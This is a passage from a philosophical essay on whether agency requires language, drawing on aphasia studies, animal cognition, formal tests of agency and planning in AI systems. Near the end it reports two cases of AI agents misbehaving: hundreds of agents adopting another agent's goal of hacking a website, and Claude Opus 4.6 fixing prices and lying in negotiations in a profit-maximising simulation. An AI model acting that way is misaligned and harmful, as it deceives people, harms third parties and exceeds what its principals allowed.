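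Some patients with aphasia can still recognise false beliefs, so language may help people to acquire this ability without being necessary for using it. Language would then be a cause of the ability in humans rather than part of the ability itself. Studies of these adults also don't test all the conditions together, because the adults live among other people and homesign may have some features of a language.

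### Chimpanzees and bad evidence

Davidson denied that correcting one's behaviour amounts to recognising a mistake. Recent experiments on chimpanzees come close to testing this. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025), chimpanzees received evidence that food was in one place, chose that place, and then received evidence that it was in another. They tended to keep their first choice if the new evidence was weaker and to change it if it was stronger.

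*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) describes four experiments of this kind. The first two, with 15 chimpanzees, compared stronger and weaker evidence. The third, with 22, is more interesting because the new information did not favour the other location. A chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that location. The experimenter then revealed either a clear screen or a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it, in which case what had looked like food might have been only the picture. In a version with sound, the chimpanzee chose a container that rattled, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. The chimpanzees changed their choice significantly more often when the picture or the stone had undermined their evidence.

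Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees represent evidence and weigh it reflectively. A more modest possible explanation is that a chimpanzee sees the stone, thinks "that was only a stone" and stops expecting food there, without thinking about its own beliefs. Even this is more than an earthworm's reaction to poison, because the chimpanzee gives up its expectation when what supported it is gone.

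The fourth experiment bears on whether an animal can treat another's choice as evidence without sharing a language. A chimpanzee made a choice, and then a competitor made the opposite one. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had looked at any evidence, but not always what the evidence was. Chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did. The effect was barely statistically significant.

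Other results are less impressive. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) tested whether 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs would stop following an informant who had proved unreliable. None of the three groups responded selectively to unreliability in this way. Two-year-olds have usually begun to talk, so beginning to talk is evidently not enough to produce this ability.

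Chimpanzees are also uncertain where a logical person would be sure. In one task, an experimenter hides food in one cup of each of two pairs and then reveals what is in one cup. If that cup is empty, the other cup in its pair must have food, so the chimpanzee should stay with that pair. If it has food, the chimpanzee should switch to the other pair. Two of the three remaining cups are in the other pair, so an animal choosing at random would switch 66 per cent of the time. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (2025) compares new results with an earlier experiment in which chimpanzees switched 52 per cent of the time after an empty cup and 85 per cent after a full one. They leaned the right way in both cases but did not seem certain where the food was. The new experiment, with several kinds of great ape, found a smaller difference, 60 per cent after an empty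 cup and 69 per cent after a full one, and the chimpanzees in it did not show the effect.

### Hunters that live mostly alone

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* are a better test of the social condition than chimpanzees, which live in groups. The spiders hunt other spiders, some of which can eat them, and often take a roundabout route to a good place to attack.

*Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on these detours. A spider climbed a tower from which it could see two boxes and the raised walkway that led to each. One box contained lures made from dead spiders, and the other contained pieces of leaf. The apparatus was surrounded by water, which *Portia* avoids. To reach the lures, the spider had to climb down, walk away from them and find the start of the correct walkway. After it left the tower, the experimenters removed the lures and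 leaves, so it could no longer steer by looking at them. The spiders were untrained, and each had only one try. Of those that chose a walkway, 251 chose the correct one and 15 the wrong one. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* describes a similar experiment, in which all 15 species of spider-eating jumping spider chose the correct path significantly more often than chance.

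*Portia* also seems to notice when things are not as it left them. In other experiments that Cross and colleagues review, a shutter hid a lure for 90 seconds after a spider had got ready to attack it. Fewer spiders attacked if a different kind of prey was there when the shutter rose, but turning the same prey to face another way made no difference. Spiders were also less likely to finish a detour if they had seen one prey item at the start and found two near the end, or the reverse. The two views were up to 21 minutes apart. This is the thin kind of surprise that Roskies finds in monkeys and infants, and it doesn't show that a spider ever thinks it was wrong.

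An experiment with *Portia* spiders offers a small test of Wolfendale's claim that creatures without language can only solve the problems they evolved to solve. Experimenters put each spider on an island in a tray of water, from which it could escape by leaping or swimming. They chose at random which method would work, then made waves that carried the spider forward if it used that method and back if it used the other. Spiders usually repeated a method that had worked and switched after one that had failed. Nothing suggests that *Portia* regularly crosses water in nature, but it does hunt by plucking the silk of another spider's web, trying new signals until one gets the response it wants. Of nine related species, the seven that hunt this way solved the island problem, and there was no evidence that the other two did. Cross and colleagues suggest that an ability that evolved for hunting had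 become useful for something else. That goes beyond a specialist's routine, but choosing between two ways of crossing water is much simpler than inventing the concept of mass.

The octopus, another largely solitary animal, has a body organised a little like the seabed machine. More than half of its neurons are in its arms. According to *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus*, an arm separated from the brain can still reach, grip with its suckers, probe, and recoil from something unpleasant. The brain seems to send general instructions and leave the arms to work out the details. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* adds that the brain has no point-by-point map of the body. When experimenters stimulated the brain's highest centres for controlling movement, several arms made the same movement, and the experimenters could not make just one arm move.

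In *In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement* (2025), researchers stimulated a detached arm, which still moved, and recorded from its nerves. Nerve activity in the first tenth of a second helped to predict how the arm would move. In *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* (2025), intact octopuses searched for something hidden inside a dome, using three, four or five arms at once while the others held on outside. The arms may carry out some of this sweeping search with little help from the brain.

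An octopus's arms, like the mine's crawlers, are parts of a single agent. A detached arm still recoils, but a vertebrate's limb can also recoil with little or no help from the brain, because the spinal cord controls many reflexes. The whole octopus can find its way to a goal it can no longer see. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* describes experiments in which octopuses saw food behind a barrier, entered an opaque corridor and had to choose between two exits. They chose correctly about three times in four. An octopus's goals are easy to recognize, even though its nervous system is strange.

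No solitary animal is known to plan nearly as far ahead as a person does. *Portia* plans a short walk, whereas the seabed machine surveys ore years before it needs the ore. A defender of the bounded view may attribute this to solitary animals having nobody to reason with, but their brains also differ from ours. Cross and colleagues estimate that even much larger spiders have only tens of thousands of neurons, compared with about 85 billion in a human brain. As long as no solitary animal has anything like a human brain, we cannot tell from observing animals how much of the difference in planning comes from living alone.

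### Wrong, or merely unwelcome?

If someone takes your lunch, you may be annoyed only because you are hungry. If you also object when someone takes a stranger's lunch, you seem to think that taking lunches is wrong. So researchers looking for norms in animals often test whether an animal will punish a wrong done to another.

There is little evidence that chimpanzees do this. *The emergence of human prosociality*, a 2014 review, describes an experiment in which dominant chimpanzees could punish a thief by collapsing its food table. They did so when the stolen food had been theirs, but not when it had belonged to another chimpanzee, even a relative. Subordinate chimpanzees do leave a dominant animal's food alone, but the review notes that fear of retaliation is enough to explain this. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* mentions a large study of chimpanzee behaviour in which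 outsiders intervened in only 14 of 175 observations. It does find precursors of norms, such as taking revenge on behalf of relatives or allies.

The answer also depends on how demanding the definition of a norm is. Cecilia Heyes distinguishes three parts of human norm psychology, which Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, summarise as compliance (acting to win approval), enforcement (rewarding what one likes and protesting against what one doesn't) and commentary (talking about what is appropriate). In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, Heyes says that compliance and enforcement are enough for implicit norms, whereas explicit norms require commentary and therefore language. If newcomers to a group of vervet monkeys ate what the group ate *because* the others rewarded this or punished eating anything else, she would count it as normative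 behaviour, even if the monkeys had no idea of what was typical of their group.

Brandom could not accept this as it stands. Hattiangadi's objection to his hominids applies equally to the monkeys, since nothing in a bite or a shove determines which rule it enforces. Heyes's test may reveal an early stage of human norms, but it would not show that a monkey thinks another has eaten incorrectly. In *Human and nonhuman norms*, Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024) say there is "only suggestive evidence" for norms in nonhuman communities, though they think humans and other animals share many of the mechanisms that produce norms.

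At about three, human children show clearer signs of treating some actions as incorrect. If an adult shows them how to play a new game and a puppet then plays it differently, they will often protest that this isn't how it goes, even though the puppet has taken nothing from them. But three-year-olds can talk, so their protests don't show whether a creature without language could treat something as incorrect. In infants, disapproval is much harder to distinguish from surprise or dislike.

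If chimpanzees really have no norms, that is awkward for Brandom as well as for those who hoped to find norms in animals. Chimpanzees appear to drop an expectation when the evidence for it turns out to be bad. If they do this without ever holding one another to a standard, that would suggest that sensitivity to evidence came before shared norms and does not depend on them.

### Thoughts in the eyes of the experimenter

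Defenders of the bounded view can accept all of these results and deny that any of them involves thought. They can say that the animals, like Brandom's frogs and maze robots, have only derived intentionality. On this view, when an experimenter writes that a chimpanzee believed the food was behind the glass, the experimenter has chosen that sentence to describe an animal that only moved from one place to another.

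Nothing an animal could do seems able to refute this. Even if *Portia* planned a route a year ahead, a defender could describe the planning as a more elaborate response to its surroundings, as Davidson described his imaginary robot. Only taking part in a practice of giving reasons would count, and a creature that did so would meet the bounded view's conditions. So no creature that failed the conditions could provide evidence against them.

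The reply could still be true, but this leaves it depending entirely on the arguments of Davidson and Brandom, which have serious gaps. Defenders who rely on it also can't use animals as evidence for their own view. If they say that spiders plan only short trips *because* they can't talk, they are making an ordinary causal claim, and a spider that planned for next year would count against it.

The men with aphasia are a harder case for the reply than any animal is. After finding a rule, G.S. sometimes drew a diagram of it. One diagram showed a rule that reversed the numbers, and another showed a rule that inserted each number's position after it. If only speakers have thoughts of their own, then G.S. had them before his illness, and now his examiners merely attribute thoughts to him, even though he finds the rules as well as people who can speak.

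A defender might say that his diagrams are enough of a language, since others can check them against the lists and point out his mistakes. This seems reasonable, but it weakens the linguistic condition considerably, because a machine could then satisfy it without using words, by drawing accurate diagrams of its own rules and correcting them when somebody pointed out an error.

Or a defender might say that G.S. has thoughts because he once had a language. On this view, whether he has thoughts depends on how he acquired his abilities, so the defender has to explain why nothing could acquire them in another way.

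### People who fail the condition

Some people have never been able to interpret what others say or give reasons for what they do. Tumulty (2008), in *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons*, argues that theories like Davidson's seem to imply that we are mistaken to think severely impaired people have minds. She thinks that Brandom, Richard Rorty and Wilfrid Sellars have a similar problem. She says that her point is about minds and implies nothing about how we ought to treat anyone.

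The implication is hard to believe. A mother who says that her son wants the red blocks and not the green ones may be wrong about the colour, but she is surely right that he can want things. People have also made the opposite mistake of seeing too little thought in others. In Dolan (2026), *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language*, Hope Kean points out that others can easily mistake a profound difficulty with language for a loss of intellect. A theory that treats a lack of language as proof of a lack of thought would require us to make this mistake.

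John McDowell, who also connects human experience with the ability to judge, has a less drastic view of animals. Tumulty explains that, for McDowell, animals are really aware of objects such as predators and prey, whether or not we find it useful to describe them that way. A defender of the bounded view could say the same about people who cannot give reasons. But they would then have to give up the claim that such mental states exist only for an interpreter, which is the easiest way to dismiss the examples of the spider and the chimpanzee.

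People who can give and assess reasons maintain the shared patterns of human life, and Tumulty instead proposes that anyone who lives a human life with them belongs to the "space of reasons", Sellars's name for the realm in which things can be justified. A severely impaired person can belong to it without being at home in it. Her proposal avoids insulting the mother and her son, but Tumulty accepts that it has a drawback. She says it applies to any individual who lives such a life, "whether biologically human or not", and she leaves open whether a member of another species ever could.

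If belonging to the space of reasons depended partly on who a creature lived among, a robot that had grown up in a family might belong while another with exactly the same abilities, working alone on the seabed, did not. That would be a good reason to say that the two robots lived different lives, but a poor one for saying that only the first could want anything.

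## Evidence from machines that act without language

Spiders, octopuses and chimpanzees share ancestors with us, so their agency may be a simpler version of ours. Some machines have no such ancestry and have never learned a language. They learned to act by solving puzzles or playing games, and researchers can read and change the activity inside them far more precisely than in an animal. It is hard to know what to look for, because an observer who looks for humanlike behaviour will miss agents that behave differently. Several researchers have therefore tried to devise tests that apply to anything that takes in signals and produces behaviour.

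### Goals and fixed rules

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. An observer watches a system and tries to predict its behaviour in two ways. If the system is a *device*, it follows a fixed rule that pairs each situation with a response. If it is an *agent*, it does whatever best serves some goal, apart from occasional slips. The observer starts with no preference between the two and compares how well they predicted what happened. Suppose that the possible goals, taken together, gave the observed behaviour a probability of *G*, and the possible rules gave it a probability of *D*. Then, by Bayes' theorem:

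probability that the system is an agent = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A rule could depend only on what was directly in front of the triangle and on its last move, which makes 24 possible situations. A goal was to reach one of the balloons. In one run, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The goals gave its exact sequence of moves a probability of about 1 in 82,000, and the rules gave it about 1 in 77 million. Both numbers are tiny because any particular sequence of moves is unlikely, as any particular hand of cards is, but only their relative size matters:

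0.0000123 / (0.0000123 + 0.000000013) ≈ 0.999

The observer should be about 99.9 per cent sure that the triangle is an agent. A triangle that ran in circles counted as a device, and so did one that turned whenever it met a wall, even though one might say it wanted to avoid walls. An agent doesn't have to be efficient, since a triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent.

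The calculation includes nothing about language, neighbours or norms, but its result depends on which goals the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to another. The triangle was almost certainly an agent if the observer allowed for changes of goal, but if the observer assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, the rules predicted the moves much better than agency did. A triangle that headed for an empty corner would cause a similar problem, because none of the four goals was a corner.

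In theory, an observer could consider every goal that a computer program can specify and give more weight to shorter programs. Nobody can carry out this calculation in full, and it would blur the distinction between goals and rules. A "rule" could be a program that works out the best move for a goal, so descriptions based on rules would never do much worse than those based on goals. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that they tried their test only in small grid worlds. It attempts a related measure, which also takes account of a system's internal workings, in more complex settings.

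### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. The paper criticises tests that consider only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe could pass such a test, because its behaviour perfectly fits the goal of stopping the water. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would do nothing differently to block it.

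In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse heads left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. Heading left then gives it a 0.7 chance of getting the cheese. If the mouse starts heading left after enough trials to discover the change, its choice must depend on where its steps take it. If it also changes direction when the experimenter moves the cheese, its goal is to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,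 a set of such experiments is enough to work out which parts of a system are decisions and what those decisions are for.

The diver could run a similar test on the seabed machine without talking to it. She could reverse a pump so that it floods a tunnel it used to drain, and then wait. The machine would pass if it replaced the pump or began to run it only where it had a use for water.

A thermostat would not adapt if someone replaced its heater with a cooler. It would keep turning the cooler on in a cold room. Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat is not an agent by itself, but that the thermostat *together with its designers* is, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. They say much the same about most reinforcement learning systems, which would have behaved differently if trained in a different world but no longer adapt once training is over. On this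 view, simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that made them.

### Agency relative to a frame

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their verdict depends on which variables an investigator includes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point to every part of agency. They start from the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, but treat having a goal and adapting to it as separate conditions, along with having a boundary and being the source of one's actions. They argue that applying any of these conditions first requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call a full set of such choices a reference frame.

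The boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on the frame we choose. If a woman feels her way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings. Goals are even harder to pin down. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves exactly as though that were its goal. Indifference between all outcomes fits every possible behaviour, because anything an indifferent system did would serve its preferences equally well. To exclude such cases, an observer needs some further principle, such as Dennett's idea that a goal has to be useful for prediction. Adaptation also depends on the frame. A program that always gives the same answer to the same question is adaptive if we count any change in its answers from one question to the next, but fixed if we count only changes in its answer to the same question.

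Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they call the choice arbitrary, which seems too strong. The speed of a train depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but once we choose, there is a right answer, and some choices are more useful than others. For example, a frame in which a rock blocking a pipe is an agent would not help someone trying to clear the pipe.

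The argument by Abel and colleagues affects the dispute over the bounded view. A defender of that view could propose a frame in which a goal counts only if the system can justify it to others. The seabed machine would not be an agent in that frame, though it is one in Dennett's. If Abel and colleagues are right, we can't determine which frame to use by measuring the machine, so the defender still needs an argument like Davidson's or Brandom's. But we can investigate what a machine can do without choosing a frame, including whether it works out the effects of its moves before making them.

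### Plans inside a puzzle-playing network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. Its only input is the layout of an eight-by-eight grid. Unlike some game-playing systems, it has no built-in model of its world to search through before each move. It still plays as though it plans, and it plays better with extra time before its first move. A large stock of habits might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues examined the network's internal workings.

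The researchers guessed that a planner would need to represent, for each square, whether it will later step onto the square and from which direction, and whether it will later push a box off the square and in which direction. They trained simple classifiers (probes) to read this information from the network's activity. These probes predicted the network's later moves far better than similar probes given only the puzzle, so the information came from the network's activity and wasn't worked out from the puzzle by the probes.

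When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the grid, the arrows usually formed routes from the boxes to the targets. The network seemed to build these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, working on several at once. It sometimes began a short route that wouldn't work and replaced it with a longer one. Its plans improved while the researchers made it stand still for five steps.

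They then altered the network's plans. They designed puzzles in which the network could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. They added the activity pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short path, and the pattern for a step in the right direction at the start of the long path. When they did this in the last of the network's three layers, it solved the puzzle by the long path 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random patterns of similar strength. In other puzzles they tried to make the network push a box the long way round. This worked 80.6 per cent of the time in the last layer, compared with 4.1 per cent for random patterns. In the first layer it worked only 56.2 per cent of the time, compared with 31.5 per cent for random patterns.

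This is good evidence that planning requires neither language nor interaction with others. The network has never processed language and, unlike a chess player, has never had an opponent. Its route representations are also fairly close to the inner states that most defenders of the causal account think a believer must have, because changing the represented route changes the route it takes. Someone who agrees with Brandom could reply that the researchers supplied the words "never step here". They did, but they also used this interpretation to predict which change would make the network take the longer route, and they were usually right.

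This planning is narrow, however. Bush and colleagues found signs of it in a second type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it is unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The network would probably fail the test that Kenton and colleagues propose. It can handle walls appearing or disappearing during a puzzle, but if someone reversed the controls after it had stopped learning, so that "left" moved it right, it would presumably keep moving the wrong way. The ability to plan is therefore separate from the ability to learn from a change in the effects of one's actions, and the seabed machine would need both.

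The network isn't very strange either. It searches from both ends, which differs from the methods engineers usually build into such systems but is easy to follow. The network may seem familiar partly because the researchers looked for representations they had thought of themselves. A network might have concepts that nobody would think to look for.

### Chess ideas that surprised grandmasters

AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. Its training included no human games and no reward for playing like a person. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers found many human chess concepts in its network. This counts against the idea that a mind with a completely separate history must be completely foreign. AlphaZero and humans play on the same board by the same rules, and some ideas are useful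 to any player of the game.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have. Before each move, AlphaZero evaluates many ways the game might continue. The researchers compared the continuation it selected with worse ones it had evaluated, and searched for directions in the network's activity that distinguished them. Each direction was a candidate for a concept that could explain why AlphaZero selected one plan over another.

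Many of the candidates were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, so the researchers kept only those that an earlier version of AlphaZero had not yet learned but could learn from examples. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not describe these candidates consistently better than patterns from human games.

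Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Without being told what the concepts were, each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though one went only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Performance rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

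In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further along the same diagonal, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brings it back to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, so White can sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. Strong players know each part of the plan, but the combination was unfamiliar. The grandmasters called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural".

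With only four players and no comparison group, the experiment can't show exactly what the grandmasters learned. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned from the first set to look for odd moves in general. Schut and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept. If it holds up, it shows that the best human players can learn an idea that is strange to them, even when nobody can put it into words. This makes it more plausible that people could learn a foreign agent's way of thinking without first translating it into their own.

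The AlphaZero study doesn't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero knows, because the researchers selected concepts that seemed teachable. The concepts they discarded aren't evidence that some are unteachable either, since many were probably too familiar to be worth teaching. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could identify human concepts such as control of the centre in another strong chess network with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. They call the deeper representations "alien". Another possible explanation is that the earlier layers have already used those concepts and the deeper ones are selecting a move.

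AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and its opponent made moves rather than claims. A defender of the social condition could still count this as company, because the opponent exploited AlphaZero's mistakes. But then the seabed machine could also have company, by setting half its crawlers against the other half. A better reason for caution is that people had already settled what counts as winning at chess, so AlphaZero did not have to discover it.

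### A robot that absorbs other robots

Unlike the Sokoban network and AlphaZero, the robots in *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) have bodies, and these are as odd as the seabed machine's. Each robot is made of bars with magnets at both ends. A bar is 28 centimetres long and can stretch to 43. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards, but bars can join up, and a robot made of several bars can absorb more.

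In the main experiment, three bars formed a triangle and three others formed a star. The triangle absorbed the star, crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a pyramid. The pyramid then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it 66.5 per cent faster down a slope. In other experiments, a robot dropped a dead bar and replaced it with one it found, and another robot helped a flat arrangement of bars become a pyramid. Wyder and colleagues call this process robot metabolism. Their definition requires a robot to grow using its own physical abilities, with no outside help except from robots made of the same parts, and to take in only energy and robot parts.

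In all the physical experiments, a person at a keyboard sent commands to the bars or started scripts that the researchers had written in advance, so the robot did not have to decide anything. Absorbing the star was the operator's goal, and the triangle had no wants of its own. If we treat the robot and the operator as one system, as we might treat the woman and her stick, the agent in that system is the human operator.

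The experiment therefore provides little evidence about strange agency, although the robots look much more like strange agents than a chess program does. It does show that machines can repair and enlarge themselves with parts from other machines, as the seabed machine must. A planner that learned to control such a body could act to keep itself going. The robots cannot yet plan, however, and the Sokoban network, which can, has nothing to maintain.

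### Whose goals are they?

All these machines do what somebody built them to do. Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that their goals therefore belong to people. She accepts that an AI system can be a minimal agent and can set itself sub-goals while pursuing a larger goal. But in her view, the larger goal comes from the people who designed and approved it, whereas animals' goals, such as survival and reproduction, have a biological origin. Popa applies her argument even to artificial organisms that could reproduce, since they would still have offspring because of the aims of a research project.

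Others have reached similar conclusions. In *Extended human agency*, Noller (2024) treats AI as an extension of human agency. In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) say that the goals of reinforcement learning systems "remain externally set by humans".

Popa is mainly concerned with responsibility. In one of her examples, a robot toy learns to run around the flat and injures a child. She says we should hold the designers responsible, because they ought to have made safety part of the toy's purpose. This is sensible, but it leaves open whether the toy was pursuing a goal. If a badly trained guard dog bites the postman, we blame the owner, even though it was the dog that was trying to bite him.

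Dogs also show that an animal's goal can be its own even when it comes from someone else's purposes. Farmers bred sheepdogs to round up sheep because the farmers wanted this done, but the dog itself wants to do it, and it may try to round up ducks or children when no farmer has any use for this. Popa could answer that a sheepdog also wants food and safety, and no breeder had to give it those desires, whereas a chess program's only goal is the one its designers chose.

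*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the view that a goal belongs only to the human operator an "old reflex". Its counterexample is an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking a website. This shows that the immediate source of a machine's goal need not be a person. But Popa could trace the goal back to the people who designed the agent that supplied it, and she would probably find some human purpose there. She would find one behind the seabed machine too, so it is more useful to ask what keeps a goal in place now than where it first came from.

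Suppose the seabed machine still stacks ingots for its bankrupt owners, and metal becomes scarce. It can go on stacking ingots or use the metal to repair its crawlers. If it stacks ingots until it breaks down, its owners' purpose explains its behaviour better than any need of its own. If it repairs the crawlers instead, and puts its own needs first whenever they conflict with its owners' purpose, that purpose no longer explains very much, even though the company made the machine, just as breeders made the sheepdog.

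Popa's objection barely weakens the evidence about planning. Nobody designed the network's decision to take a particular box the long way round, and she would accept it as a sub-goal. The objection matters more to the question of how strange these machines are. If the Sokoban network has a goal, it is the one its designers chose, and AlphaZero tries to win by human rules. Both machines may think in unfamiliar ways, but people decided what would count as success.

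### What a decisive case would look like

A real test of the bounded view would require a machine that meets three conditions. It would need broad competence, because defenders of two tiers of agency already accept that specialists can act without language. It would need to maintain its own goals, so that nobody could treat its behaviour as a remote effect of its designers' wishes. And it could not have learned from human language or norms, because it might then have acquired a human form of agency, as agents trained on text may have done.

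| | Broad competence | Maintains its own goals | No training on human language or norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | No | No | Yes, though people chose what counts as success |
| AlphaZero | No | No | Yes, apart from the rules of chess |
| Self-assembling robots | No | No, a person controls them | Yes, but they have not learned anything |
| *Portia* spider | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seabed machine (imaginary) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

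None of the real examples has all three features. The spider comes closest to being independent, and the two networks come closest to showing that sophisticated planning can develop without words. Combining the features of different examples would be a mistake, because the dispute is about whether one thing can have all three at once.

An experiment could start by placing a machine in an environment with materials and hazards but no people. Its designers would have to give it some initial way of learning, and they might reward it for staying in working order. Popa could fairly say that this was the designers' goal, so they would then have to stop rewarding the machine and leave it alone, perhaps for years, to see whether it went on maintaining itself and its aims. They would also have to change its surroundings in ways that neither they nor the machine had prepared for, for example by reversing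 the effect of a tool, as with the mouse on the ice, or by introducing a material that behaved like nothing it had met before. Success at one or two such tasks would show little. But it would be very hard to call the machine a specialist if it repeatedly found new methods, used them for problems unlike those that had prompted them, and prepared for needs still years away.

Davidson and Brandom could still deny that such a machine had thoughts of its own, as they could with any animal. The machine would count against Wolfendale's claim that only speakers can be more than specialists. But if engineers built many machines without language, and each remained a specialist until it began to exchange something like claims with the others, that would support his view much more strongly than anything we can learn from spiders.

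## Evidence from language-using AI agents

Today's most capable artificial agents are built on language models, which are neural networks that have learned, from an enormous amount of human writing, to predict how a text continues. These agents have the broad competence that the Sokoban network and the jumping spider lack, but they acquired it from human language, so it is hard to test the bounded view with them. Whether or not they are agents, they aren't counterexamples to that view, because it requires agents to have a language and they have one.

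Language-using AI agents are still useful evidence because they separate language from things that accompany it in people. A child learns to speak while living in a body that needs food and sleep, and other people correct the child for years. A language model has no living body and had no childhood. It resembles the version of the seabed machine that had a loudspeaker, which produced fluent English although no reply changed where it dug. If a capable agent had a language but answered to no norms, the normative condition would be false even if the linguistic condition were true.

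### From predicted text to action

Developers make these systems in two stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, articles, web forums and computer code. During post-training, it completes conversations between a user and an "Assistant", and the developers adjust it until it gives the kinds of answers they want. To turn the model into an agent, they let it operate other programs by writing text, so it can search the web or run code and read the results before continuing.

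In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) compare a language model on its own to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Engineers therefore give it notes to consult, prompt it to write a plan, or have several copies check one another's work. In 2024 such agents did far worse than people at long tasks because small errors accumulated. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine a recipe carried out with 98 per cent accuracy that still ends with eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge.

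That assessment is out of date. By late 2026, the best agents could complete long software tasks on their own, and they pursued goals by means that nobody had suggested. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, had to run a business and maximize its profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Anyone who took the intentional stance towards it, assuming that it wanted money and knew what its rivals charged, could have predicted this, so such a system counts as a believer by Dennett's test.

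### Does a language model act?

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models are not agents. They apply the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran set out with earlier co-authors, and conclude that a language model fails two and only partly meets the third.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model doesn't mark itself off from its surroundings as a bacterium does, because people maintain it. It is even hard to say whether the model is the text passing through, the mathematical operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing. The model also has no norms of its own, because nothing it writes puts its existence at risk, and engineers chose the measure of error that its training reduced. Nor is a bare model the source of what it does, since it only responds to a prompt. They concede that a model working from its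 own notes can partly change the conditions it responds to.

One argument that models have no norms of their own is that they can find errors in their answers when somebody asks, but never notice them otherwise. This is no longer true. Marks and colleagues quote a smaller Claude model that was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It answered no, then corrected itself and apologised, although nobody had objected.

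Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the correction didn't protect anything the model needs, since the model keeps running whether or not its sums are right. This is the stronger part of their case, and it doesn't depend on language. If they are right, fluent speech isn't enough for agency, and the model lacks something that the silent seabed machine mostly has. Their definition would then rank the seabed machine above the model, the reverse of the ranking Davidson's definition gives.

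They call the model an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". Its sentences have the structure of purposeful speech because people with purposes wrote the texts it learned from. They compare talking to it with imagining an absent friend's replies, except that the model's replies come from outside the user's imagination. This account fits a question-and-answer session well, but it is less convincing about the price-fixing, because a model that fixes prices is doing something its users need to know about, whoever wrote the texts it learned from.

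### Can it mean what it writes?

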